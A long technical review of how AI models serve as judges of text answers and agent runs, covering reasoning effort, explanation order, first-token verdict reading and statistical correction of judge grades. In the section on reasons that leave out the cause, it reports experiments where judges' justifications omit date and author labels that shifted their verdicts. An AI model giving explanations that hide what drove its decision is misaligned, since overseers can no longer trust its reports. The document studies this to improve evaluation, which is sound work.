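| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Leaving out the explanation added an average of 6.5 points to the weighted scores but only 1.4 to the printed ones. This is what one would expect if the explanation had been obscuring differences that appear only in the probabilities. Most of the gain came from the three small models. For GPT-4o, the best version without an explanation beat the best version with one by 0.6 points, and the explanation helped slightly with printed scores.

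When the judge had to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring them, however, an explanation improved accuracy for every model except GPT-4o on RewardBench. With weighted judgments, Llama 3.1 8B reached 74.2% on RewardBench with an explanation and 68.6% without. On the chatbot answers of MT-Bench, Prometheus 2 fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without an explanation, below the 50% expected from guessing. Victor Wang and colleagues think that comparing two answers demands more of a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of the information it removes.

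These results seem to conflict with the Qwen3 experiments. On RewardBench's maths and code questions, leaving out the explanation raised Llama's accuracy from 70.2% to 81.9%, whereas thinking raised Qwen3 4B's from 77.1% to 96.1%. But the studies switched off different kinds of reasoning: Llama briefly explained each answer separately, while Qwen3, which is trained in long reasoning, compared the two answers. When Llama also had to choose between two answers, explaining raised its accuracy on the same questions from 64.6% to 78.3%.

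The narrowing result therefore applies most clearly to older or small models that write a short explanation and then a score. Victor Wang and colleagues tried one explanation prompt per setting, generated the explanation by always picking the most probable token, and did not average over several explanations. It is unknown whether long native thinking narrows a current model's scores on agent runs as much.

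### More effort, or a clearer task

Once a model is thinking, turning up the effort seems to matter less than switching thinking on. Navasardyan and colleagues found that wrong verdicts on robot videos came with longer reasoning, but they never varied the effort on the same runs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* does vary it. Three inexpensive judges graded text answers against written criteria, 5,003 judgements in all, first at their default effort and then at high effort:

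| Judge | Change in accuracy | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 points | 1.45× | 1.25× |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.5 points | 2.80× | 2.08× |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −0.4 points | 1.16× | 1.12× |

High effort changed individual verdicts, but often no more than a rerun at the default setting would. On a sample of 529 judgements, Luna matched its original verdict 83.7% of the time at high effort and 83.6% of the time when rerun at the default setting. After correction for multiple testing, the change in accuracy was statistically significant in only one of the 27 combinations of judge and dataset, a gain of 2.5 points for Gemini on student essays.

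The experiment tested a limited range of reasoning, because it had no condition with thinking off, all the judges also returned explanations, and Luna and Gemini were already at medium effort by default. Medium and high effort may be too close together to show much difference. Luna is the only judge that also appears in *OSWorld-Pro*, where moving from medium to high effort raised its mean score by 1.6 points and moving from high to maximum raised it by another 2.8.

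Another possible reason why effort achieved so little is that the judges didn't know conventions the human raters shared. On the essays, the raters had worked from the original benchmark's instructions, while the judges received shorter rubrics. Luna's grade matched the human one on only 14.1% of the essay criteria, mainly because its grades were on average well over a level too low. High effort changed this accuracy by 0.1 points. A judge can't work out an unstated convention by thinking about the essay for longer, much as Sol could not have known the annotators' rules on feasibility.

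Grading all of an essay's criteria in one call, instead of one criterion per call, helped more on the same essays. It raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. But Luna's accuracy fell by 5.3 points on another dataset, and DeepSeek's accuracy on the essays barely changed.

Feng and colleagues found that the open model gpt-oss-120b made somewhat more consistent choices at high reasoning effort than at low. In a separate test, having a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers reduced inconsistent pairs by 16.1%. They conclude that without a fixed rubric, judges shift their criteria from one pair to the next, which more reasoning about each pair might not prevent.

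The clearest evidence for restructuring the task comes from medical notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether judges could find errors in notes that summarise a consultation. They made 500 pairs of notes that differ by a single error. In 298 pairs the flawed note omits a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it adds or alters one. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of the pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50–63% of the pairs with omitted facts, where guessing would give 50%.

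Rewording the prompt and taking votes changed how readily the judges flagged a note but did not make them usefully better at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing to examine, because omitted facts do not appear in the note. They had more success when the judge first listed the facts that the conversation established, then checked whether each one appeared in the note.

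One version, which uses a series of separate calls, detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the complete notes. The other, a longer prompt that does both steps in one call, detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, for between a tenth and a third of the cost. About a third of the improvement came from having the list and the rest from asking a yes-or-no question about each fact. Most omissions still went unnoticed, especially when another part of the note restated the missing fact.

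The single-call version is itself a form of written reasoning, so reasoning was useful when the judge knew what to reason about. Agents also make errors of omission, such as skipping a confirmation that the user asked for. A judge could first list the user's instructions and then look for the step that satisfies each one. Fox and colleagues tested notes, not agent runs, so any gain on runs would still have to be measured.

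### When to pay for reasoning

When Zhang and colleagues read individual cases, they found that reasoning improved verdicts that required checking intermediate results, but made no difference when the better answer was obvious at a glance. It did harm when the judge widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations. Reasoning should help a judge recognise a completed subgoal on a desktop, since the judge has to follow a file or a setting through many screenshots. The judge probably doesn't need such checking when an agent stopped on an error message.

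Reasoning helps little when the judge lacks a definition or a convention, and it may make a wrong interpretation more convincing. Adding the missing rule to the rubric fixes this. Reasoning can also hurt when a developer needs fine differences between scores and reads them from the token probabilities after one short explanation. The developer can instead score without an explanation or average the scores over several explanations.

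A developer can also switch thinking on only for the items that need it. Zhang and colleagues train a small model, called a router, to choose between the two modes for each item. If C is the budget per item, the router aims to

maximise the expected share of correct verdicts, subject to average cost ≤ C

A router trained on one mix of items may choose badly, or overspend, when the mix changes. RACER, a method from Zhang and colleagues, trains the router for the worst mix within a set distance of the training data. It gives more weight to items the judge gets wrong when calculating accuracy, and to expensive items when calculating cost. With the strength of this weighting set to 1, a wrongly judged item counts about 2.7 times as much as a correctly judged one. Zhang and colleagues report that RACER achieved better accuracy for its cost than other routers when the mix changed, but they tested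 it on pairs of text answers rather than on agent behaviour.

For agent runs, the saving would often be smaller because reading the run can cost more than thinking about it. Before choosing an effort level, a developer could grade a labelled sample of runs with thinking off and at several effort levels, then compare the results on each criterion. Sol's mean score was the same at extra high and maximum effort, but at maximum its progress score was 3.1 points higher and its feasibility score was 3.4 points lower.

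## Whether the explanation comes first, and whether it is the real reason

A developer who wants a written rationale also has to decide whether the judge writes it before or after the score. Agent benchmarks use both orders. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), the judge analyses the agent's run and then prints TRUE or FALSE. In *SaaSBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on business software, the judge prints a score and then a brief explanation. Experiments on text show that the order can change scores substantially, but their results conflict on which order is more accurate. Other experiments show that a judge's stated reasons can omit a factor that changed its verdict.

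### Why the order could matter

Only text that the judge writes before the score can affect it. If P(a | b) is the probability of a given b, the judge's two steps are

explanation first: P(explanation | run), then P(score | run, explanation)

score first: P(score | run), then P(explanation | run, score)

A judge that lists three mistakes before scoring is unlikely to give full marks, which makes the score more accurate if the mistakes are real and less accurate if they aren't. When the score comes first, the judge may choose reasons that support it.

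With native thinking on, the real order of a "score first" answer is thinking, score, explanation, so swapping the last two should matter less.

### Order experiments since 2024

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had GPT models rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). A higher score is therefore a harsher one. These are GPT-4's averages over ten trials:

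| Output | June 2023 version | November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 3.13 | 6.74 |
| Score, then reasons | 3.26 | 7.69 |
| Reasons, then score | 5.34 | 7.54 |

Putting the reasons first lowered the June version's scores by about two points but made almost no difference to the November version's. Asking for reasons affected the November version more than their position did, raising its average by almost a point even when the reasons came after the score. The judge wrote those reasons too late for them to affect the score, but the instruction to "point out the issues" was already in the prompt and could have affected it. With a different output format, though, asking for reasons after the score lowered the November version's average from 8.18 to 7.55.

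None of this shows which order is more accurate, because Chen and colleagues did not compare the scores with human ones. Every set contained at least one problem, so the harsher scores may be better, but nobody measured how severe the problems were. The prompt also had special rules, such as giving more weight to the number of issues than to their impact. Without those rules, most scores for one set fell and the differences between the orders shrank, so writing the reasons first may mainly have helped the judge apply them.

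*Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (Jia, Komma and colleagues, 2024) did compare a judge's ratings with human ones. The judge, the small open model Falcon 7B, rated conversations between users and an assistant. Its Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.23 when it analysed the conversation first and 0.10 when it gave the rating first. Analysis first did better on 12 of 14 measures, but most of these are precision, recall and F1 figures for the same verdicts, so they are not independent. When the rating came first, the judge labelled nearly every conversation defective and correctly labelled only 1% of the satisfactory ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.50, compared with 0.63 for analysis first. The analysis-first prompt also listed four things to examine, including the user's goal and feedback, so some of the gain may come from that list.

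The 2026 results are smaller and less consistent. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested fact-checking on 500 claims, with the evidence supplied. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 69.7% of claims when the verdict came first and 72.5% when the justification came first. Qwen3 8B, with thinking on, fell from 89.5% to 88.0%. These differences are about 14 and 7 claims, from single runs, and could be due to chance. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a judge of short text continuations agreed better with people when it gave its score first. Scoring first also cut its output from about 150 tokens to 10, because the explanation was no longer needed.

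*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed comparison. Two judges, Qwen2.5 3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met written criteria. They wrote a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Writing the critique after the verdict was the most accurate method in five of eight settings, measured against the majority verdict of three larger models. Compared with writing the critique first, this order led the judges to recognise more of the criteria that an answer met, but also to pass more of the criteria that the answer didn't meet. A developer worried about over-crediting agents might therefore still prefer the critique first.

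Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts to train other models. Judging first and writing the critique afterwards produced the best or joint-best model in 12 of 16 comparisons. The gains were clearest with the small Qwen judge, while the differences with GPT-OSS-20B were mostly small. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, errors in the critique make its verdict less accurate.

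In seven of the eight settings, the critique also supported the verdict better when it came second. This isn't necessarily an advantage, because a critique that the judge writes to fit a verdict should fit it whether or not the verdict is right. Even so, Falcon's explanations sometimes failed to match the ratings it had just given.

Evidence on current models is indirect. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), GPT-6 Luna rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. With one prompt, Luna first rated whether the reasons were true and whether following the explanation would get the request allowed, then rated overall quality. Its quality rating had a 0.94 chance of putting a good explanation above a bad one with this prompt, and a 0.89 chance when it rated quality alone. Answering the first two questions seems to have improved the quality rating, though just reading them may have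 been enough.

No published experiment appears to have swapped the order of the explanation and the score when judging agent runs. In the closest result, Mohammadi changed the output format for a judge of support-desk runs and got the same decisions and rationales on all 441. However, that judge saw only the agent's final reply, and the new format may not have changed the order. A developer can test the effect of order on a labelled sample of runs if both prompts contain the same criteria and request for reasons.

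### Reading the verdict from the first token

Some developers read the verdict from the probabilities for the judge's first token, without having it write an answer. This is fast, but it assumes that the judge was about to give a verdict. Suppose a judge is comparing answers X and Y, and the probabilities for its first token are 0.90 for "Let", 0.06 for "X" and 0.04 for "Y". A program that looks only at "X" and "Y" records a verdict for X, although the judge was about to start reasoning. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token except the allowed answers, forces the same choice.

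Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured the effect on five small open judges of text answers, with native thinking off. Although the prompt required exactly one character, the three Qwen3 judges would have started with something else in at least one of the two answer orders on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs. Across 924 such pairs, pooled from the Qwen3 judges, the verdict from the forced reading flipped 89.7% of the time when the answers swapped places, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write a full answer.

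A flip means that the judge chose the same position both times. In 827 of the 829 forced flips, it chose the first position, so the forced verdicts mostly reflected which answer came first. The fully written verdicts also did poorly, given that random guessing would flip half the time. Both methods were close to chance in accuracy on these pairs, so forcing a verdict changed overall accuracy by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, but it raised the measured order bias by as much as 22 points.

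When a judge began with a verdict, the reasoning that followed sometimes reached the opposite one. This happened on 5.5% of pairs for Qwen3 4B and on none for Llama 3.1 8B.

The problem also depends on small details of the prompt. Qwen3 8B opened with a verdict in both orders on 50.6% of JudgeBench pairs when the answers were called X and Y, and on 67.6% when they were called 1 and 2. Villuri and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often this happens in each set-up. They also suggest reading only the first token where the judge would open with a verdict, and generating a full answer otherwise. In their tests, this avoided 85.5% of the generation, but it keeps the errors from judges that change their verdicts.

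When a program forces a judge to grade a single agent run as "pass" or "fail", the judge could lean towards one of those words, which would look like leniency or severity. A developer can check how much probability the judge assigns to the two words before relying on the ratio of their probabilities.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

A rationale can be sensible and still fail to identify what produced the grade. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes this distinction and argues that a plausible rationale is evidence only that the model can write one. An experimenter can test whether the rationale names the real cause by altering something that shouldn't affect the grade, then checking whether the grade changes and whether the rationale mentions what was altered.

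In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A sentence in the prompt described one text as recent (2025) and the other as old (1950). They then swapped the descriptions without changing the texts.

| Texts and judge | Chose first text when it was "new" | Chose first text when it was "old" | Shift |
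|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers, GPT-4o | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Factual answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Stories, GPT-4o | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Stories, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

Labels about the author also changed the judges' verdicts. Attributing a factual answer to a human expert instead of an unknown source shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 points. Neither judge mentioned any of the labels in its justifications, which were about clarity, fluency or completeness.

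A date could be a fair consideration for a factual answer, since science from 1950 may be out of date, but then the judge should have given it as a reason. The labels didn't decide every verdict. A 30-point shift requires only 30 of the 100 verdicts to change, and justifications that omit the date may be accurate for the rest. But some of the GPT-4o justifications must have left out a label that changed the outcome.

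The prompt required the judge to give its answer before its reason, so the reason could not have caused the verdict. The experiment shows that an explanation given after the verdict can leave out something that influenced it. If the explanation came first, it might mention the date, or the date might still go unmentioned while affecting which strengths the judge identifies.

Some judges do mention such labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. On factual answers, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its justifications and Qwen3 235B in 57%, while the other four judges never did. The date still shifted these two judges by 37 and 32 points respectively. On stories, Gemma never mentioned the date and Qwen mentioned it 5% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned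 it on stories either, though it shifted by 71 points. This experiment also put the verdict before the justification, and newer judges may behave differently.

Counting how often a model mentions a hint is an imperfect test of honesty. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model can repeat a hint while reasoning independently, or bring it up only to reject it, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The change in verdicts is therefore the stronger evidence, and the missing mention shows only that someone reading the justifications would not have discovered the change.

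### The same verdict for different reasons

Another way to test a rationale is to repeat the grading and see whether the judge gives the same reasons. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges check whether 320 machine-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. Each judge graded each text 90 times at temperature zero, writing its justification before the yes-or-no answer. The answers agreed more than 99% of the time on average.

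The justifications agreed much less. For each question, a program extracted the main number, quotation or claim from every justification and grouped those that matched. Reasoning stability is the share of the runs in the largest group:

| Question about the text | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Does the review have 200 words or fewer? | 19% |
| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review avoid corporate jargon? | 76% |
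| Does the review include at least two project examples? | 96% |

A judge asked whether a review is below a word limit might write that it has 185 words on one run and 192 on the next, and answer "yes" both times. At least one of those counts is wrong, although the answer may be right because both are below the limit. Shergadwala recommends leaving such checks to a program, which can count words exactly.

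Low stability is less worrying for matters of judgement. If a career statement contains several energetic verbs, the judge can correctly cite a different one each time. The grouping was also strict, so the same reason in different words could count as a new one. High stability doesn't show that a reason is the real one, because a judge could repeat the same false reason on every run.

### Fixing the evidence before the score

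Devasier's fact-checking experiment also tested how often a model defends a wrong verdict. It used LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in its whole answer gradually instead of writing from left to right. This let Devasier lock a wrong verdict in place and have the model write a justification around it. The justification supported the wrong verdict in 56% of cases, through faulty logic or invented facts, and contradicted it in the other 44%.

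The justification also influenced the verdict. When Devasier gave LLaDA the justifications it had written for wrong verdicts and had the model fill in only the verdict, accuracy was 57.3%. With justifications written by people, it was 97.1%. A justification can therefore cause the verdict and still be wrong. Unlike LLaDA, most judges write from left to right, so these figures may not apply to them, but they too can base a score on a false statement.

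One proposed remedy is to have the judge collect evidence before it forms a preference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the judges compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither deserved to win. Labels presented one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older, extractive program. The remedy, called Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

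1. The judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting or citing a passage for each note. It may not give a verdict.
2. The notes are locked, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes.
3. The scores determine the ranking, and the final justification must refer to the notes.

The experimenters compared this with a plain verdict plus explanation, and with a prompt that named the four criteria but locked nothing. They first showed the judges false labels, then revealed the true ones and counted how many verdicts changed:

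| Method | Ties when the judge saw no labels | Verdicts changed after the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and brief explanation | about 0% | 76–85% |
| Four named criteria | 71–84% | 76–82% |
| Evidence locked first | 82–94% | 5–22% |

Locking the evidence made the verdicts much more stable. Ties explain only part of this. A judge that calls nearly every pair a tie has few preferences to revise, but the judges with named criteria also called most pairs ties when they saw no labels, and they still changed about 80% of their verdicts after the reveal.

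Locking the evidence also helped when the experimenters padded one summary with redundant text. The share of verdicts favouring the padded summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with the plain prompt, 9 to 14 with named criteria, and at most 2 with locked evidence. The printed prompt for the named criteria puts the verdict before the explanation and has no field for notes, so those judges may not have reasoned first. Their larger rise therefore does not establish that reasoning without locked evidence is worse than no reasoning.

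These results show that the judge is stable, but not that it is accurate. A tie is the right answer for two equivalent summaries, but the same caution could make the judge miss a real difference elsewhere. The prompt showed the labels while the judge wrote its notes. If a false label influenced a note, locking the notes would preserve the mistake, and the judge would look stable because it failed to correct itself. Hiding the labels until the notes are complete would be safer. The results also lack confidence intervals and repeated runs with different random seeds.

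Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations changed heavily under the labels even when the verdict didn't, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their formula is

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

A distance of 0.75 requires a similarity of −0.5, which would be very unusual for two explanations of the same comparison. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed, which the paper also defines as a measure, so it is weak evidence of how much the wording changed.

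*EVIDENT* (2026) applies a similar separation to agents that operate software through its screen. The judge first lists what the screenshots show, such as prices, dates and selected filters, and is not allowed to decide at this stage whether the agent succeeded. It then checks the agent's claims against the list before assigning scores. The agent's stated thoughts don't count as evidence unless the screen shows the same information. This addresses a problem Lù and colleagues found, where judges of web agents repeated the agents' false claims as fact. The list can still be wrong if the judge misreads a screenshot.

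### Checking the rationale against the run

A person can check a rationale without knowing whether it caused the grade. If a judge passes a shopping run and writes that the agent "completed the purchase", a reviewer can look for the order confirmation. If there isn't one, the statement is false and the run needs another look.

A judge's rationale is most useful to a reviewer when it points to a particular place in the material being judged. In *LexAgentHallu* (2026), which tests legal agents, the judge must return the part of the run responsible for each violation it flags. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), which concerns text, requires word-for-word quotations with sentence numbers. A program can then reject invented quotations, so the reviewer only has to decide whether the real ones support the score.

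Human reviewers can also measure how reliable a judge's evidence is. For *EG-GRPO* (2026), people reviewed 67 claims from 10 runs by search agents. In 91% of cases, the judge was right about whether the retrieved text supported the claim, and in 94% it identified the first supporting source. With so few runs, the true rates could be several points lower or higher.

A reviewer learns less about a judgement from a true statement in its rationale than from a false one. The judge may have quoted a real confirmation page but missed that the agent bought the wrong size. Steps the agent skipped are especially hard to catch by checking the rationale, because they leave nothing to quote. The reviewer therefore needs the user's instructions as well as the judge's evidence.

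A fluent explanation may also persuade reviewers to accept a wrong grade. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), raters decide whether an answer is correct after seeing either the answer alone or the answer with its justification. A developer could test a judge in a similar way by showing reviewers the run and the judge's grade, with and without the rationale, and counting how many right and wrong grades they accept. A useful rationale would help reviewers reject the wrong grades. If they accept more grades of both kinds, the rationale makes the judge more convincing but doesn't help reviewers find its mistakes.

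## Correcting and combining grades by statistics

A developer who can't improve the judge can still correct its grades afterwards, using a small set of runs that people have labelled. The four methods for this are correcting the pass rate, mapping scores onto the human scale, combining many judge grades with a few human ones, and averaging several judges. Most tests of these methods used text answers rather than agent runs.

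### Recovering the true pass rate

The runs that a judge passes include successes it recognised and failures it missed:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example of 100 runs, the judge passed 90%, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.30, so

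(0.90 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.30 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80

That is the right answer, but only because the error rates came from the same 100 runs. On new runs, a different grade on one labelled run can move the corrected rate by several points. The judge caught six of the 20 failures. If it had caught five, the specificity would be 0.25, and the corrected rate for new runs with the same observed rate would be 0.75. If it had caught seven, the corrected rate would be 0.83.

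This sensitivity comes from the denominator, Youden's J, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Dividing by a J of 0.25 multiplies any error in the observed rate by four. A judge no better than chance has a J of zero, which leaves the formula undefined.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval that covers both sources of uncertainty, the graded runs and the labelled ones. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance is

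[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate on n graded runs, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ and q₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled successes and failures. If the example judge grades 1,000 new runs and again passes 90%, the corrected rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 23 points each way, capped at 100%. The 100 human labels alone give 80% plus or minus 8 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by using only those labels.

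Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is better than estimating the rate directly from the same number of human labels. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must exceed about 85%. If both are 90%, the correction is better only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. They checked seven judges against this condition using votes between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier set of chatbot answers, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

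In simulations with 1,000 graded and 200 labelled answers, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did. The number of labels a developer needs varies a lot. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels bring the interval's width below 10 percentage points, but the case is favourable. The judge has a specificity of 0.7, so it would pass 30% of answers if every answer were wrong. It does pass 30%, so the corrected rate is zero and the interval can extend only upwards. If the judge passed 50%, the same formula would give a width of about 21 points. Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling about ten successes and ten failures first, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

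*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a text task, in which GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. A judge with that specificity would call 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were, so any observed rate below 3.2% becomes zero after correction. The analysis computed intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers, because comments on the same paper are related, and redrawing the two error rates each time. A developer whose agent attempts each task several times should resample whole tasks for the same reason.

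The correction can't fix a measurement that doesn't respond to failures. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used simulated conversations to study a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations, although human review confirmed 23 defects in them. When the observed defect rate is zero, the formula returns zero or less, whatever the true rate.

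Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these misses to the rubric, which had no category for mistakes in tracking or confirming an order, and to the software around the judge. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed check, and it never used the judge's quality scores. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate failed none of them. Even when a gate flags something, low sensitivity makes the correction very rough. If a gate flags 10% of conversations and catches a fifth of the defective ones, the true defect rate is 50% if there are no false alarms, but 33% if the gate also flags 5% of the sound conversations (a specificity of 0.95).

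### Mapping scores onto the human scale

For numeric grades, the developer can fit a function that converts the judge's scores to the human scale. Isotonic regression chooses the function with the smallest squared error against the human scores, among those that never map a higher judge score to a lower result. Quantile matching instead aligns the two distributions. If 20% of the judge's scores are 70 or below, and 20% of the human scores are 10 or below, it maps 70 to 10.

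The five runs in the first section have reference scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 and judge scores of 70, 75, 80, 85 and 95. The judge's order is right, so either quantile matching or isotonic regression can reduce the mean absolute error from 31 points to zero. If the judge instead gave 80 to the run whose reference score is 30 and 75 to the run whose reference score is 50, quantile matching would map 75 to 30 and 80 to 50, leaving both runs 20 points out. Isotonic regression would give both runs 40, which halves the error but leaves them tied. No function that preserves the judge's order can rank the better run higher.

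*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 methods of mapping judges' scores to human ratings of text answers, summaries and dialogue, all on five-point scales. The four main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller open models. A version of quantile matching that updates after each new label reduced the median error from about 0.77 to 0.53 points and raised exact matches with the human score from about 42% to 55%. The median Spearman correlation was 0.494 both before and after mapping, so the judges were no better at ranking answers as people did.

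Quantile matching came first overall, though its lead was clearest on a measure that favours it by design. This measure is how far scores would have to move, on average, to make the judge's distribution match the human one. Quantile matching scored 0.26 and a variant using the judge's probabilities scored 0.24, while all the other methods, including isotonic regression, scored 0.29 or more. A judge that assigned scores at random could match the human distribution perfectly, so this measure is little guide to the accuracy of individual grades. Another method had a slightly lower mean absolute error, at 0.52.

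The mappings needed few labels. Methods fitted in one go improved by only 4.3% when Subasic and colleagues gave them all the available labels instead of a tenth of them, and stopping after 200 labels usually left a method's error within about 6% of its lowest. However, no method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own rubric. Many agent benchmarks also have separate criteria for each task, so a single mapping for all tasks may not work there either.

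A developer can also choose a fixed set of items, called anchors, that every new judge must grade. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, selected 32 recorded conversations between strangers, whose success the participants had rated. A new judge scores these 32, and its later scores are then shifted and stretched to give the same mean and spread as the human ratings:

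mapped score = human mean + (human spread / judge spread) × (score − judge mean)

This reduced the average distance between the judges' and the human score distributions from about 0.7 to 0.48 on conversations outside the anchor set. Choosing the anchors carefully mattered most when there were few. With eight anchors, the distance was 0.49 if they were carefully chosen and 0.64 if they were random. With 128, there was almost no difference.

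Züfle and colleagues applied the same maps to 200 phone calls about flight bookings, 160 of them handled by AI voice agents. The maps put the judges on a common scale, reducing the average distance between different judges' overall scores from 1.44 to 0.29. But when choosing in which of two calls the task was handled better, no judge beat the rule of picking the shorter call, which was right 65.0% of the time. People were right 84.2% of the time. The calls had no human scores on the original scale, so the judges' common scale could have been wrong for these calls.

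Putting a scored example in the prompt as an anchor is a weaker version of the same idea. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), showing GPT-5.4 one chatbot answer with its score raised accuracy by one or two points, but it gave no further improvement when the judge's score was averaged over eight calls.

### Adding a few human grades to many judge grades

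Prediction-powered inference uses the labelled runs to measure how far the judge's average is off, and subtracts that gap from its average on the unlabelled runs:

estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled runs − (judge's rate on labelled runs − human rate on labelled runs)

If the judge passes 90% of 1,000 unlabelled runs, and on 100 labelled runs it passed 90% and people passed 80%, the estimated pass rate is 0.90 − (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.80. The method doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity or divide by a small J. It also works for numeric scores.

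A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight. A weight of one gives the formula above, and zero ignores the judge and uses only the human labels. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Applied to 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled runs with a true success rate of 80%, their formulas give these 95% intervals:

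| Method | Example judge (sensitivity 95%, specificity 30%) | Better judge (both 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±7.8 points | ±7.8 points |
| Pass-rate correction | ±23.4 | ±5.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±8.3 | ±5.1 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±7.4 | ±4.5 |

An extra 1,000 grades are worth about as much as 11 more human labels with the example judge, and about 200 with the better judge. Statistical methods can keep a poor judge's grades from misleading the developer, but they can't add information that the grades don't contain.

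Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the pass-rate correction. The proof assumes that the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs the developer wants to measure. Lee and colleagues show how the two methods differ when this assumption fails. If the developer reuses the 100 labels for a weaker agent that succeeds 20% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the judge would pass 75% of that agent's runs. The pass-rate correction gives the correct rate, (0.75 + 0.30 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.20, while prediction-powered inference subtracts the old gap of 10 points and gives 0.65. The pass-rate correction is therefore the better choice for old labels if the error rates are unchanged, and prediction-powered inference is better when the labels are fresh and random.

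Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, adapted the method to online shopping searches, where the judge grades each result but the measure is the share of relevant results per search. An agent developer has a similar problem when the judge grades each criterion but the report needs one number per run. On public data with known answers, they combined 30 human-labelled searches with grades from Claude 3 Sonnet:

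| Searches graded by the judge | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None, human labels only | 1.04 | 4.45 |
| 300 | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.52 | 3.67 |
| 60,000 | 0.82 | 4.45 |

About 44 human-labelled searches alone would give a standard error of 3.67, so the 3,000 judge grades saved labelling roughly 14 searches. More grades shouldn't make the estimate less precise, so the lack of any gain with 60,000 probably reflects chance or a poor choice of weight. Divekar and Majumder also used 100 labelled searches and about 8,400 unlabelled ones to compare three versions of a live search system. The method picked the version that later did best in a trial with real customers.

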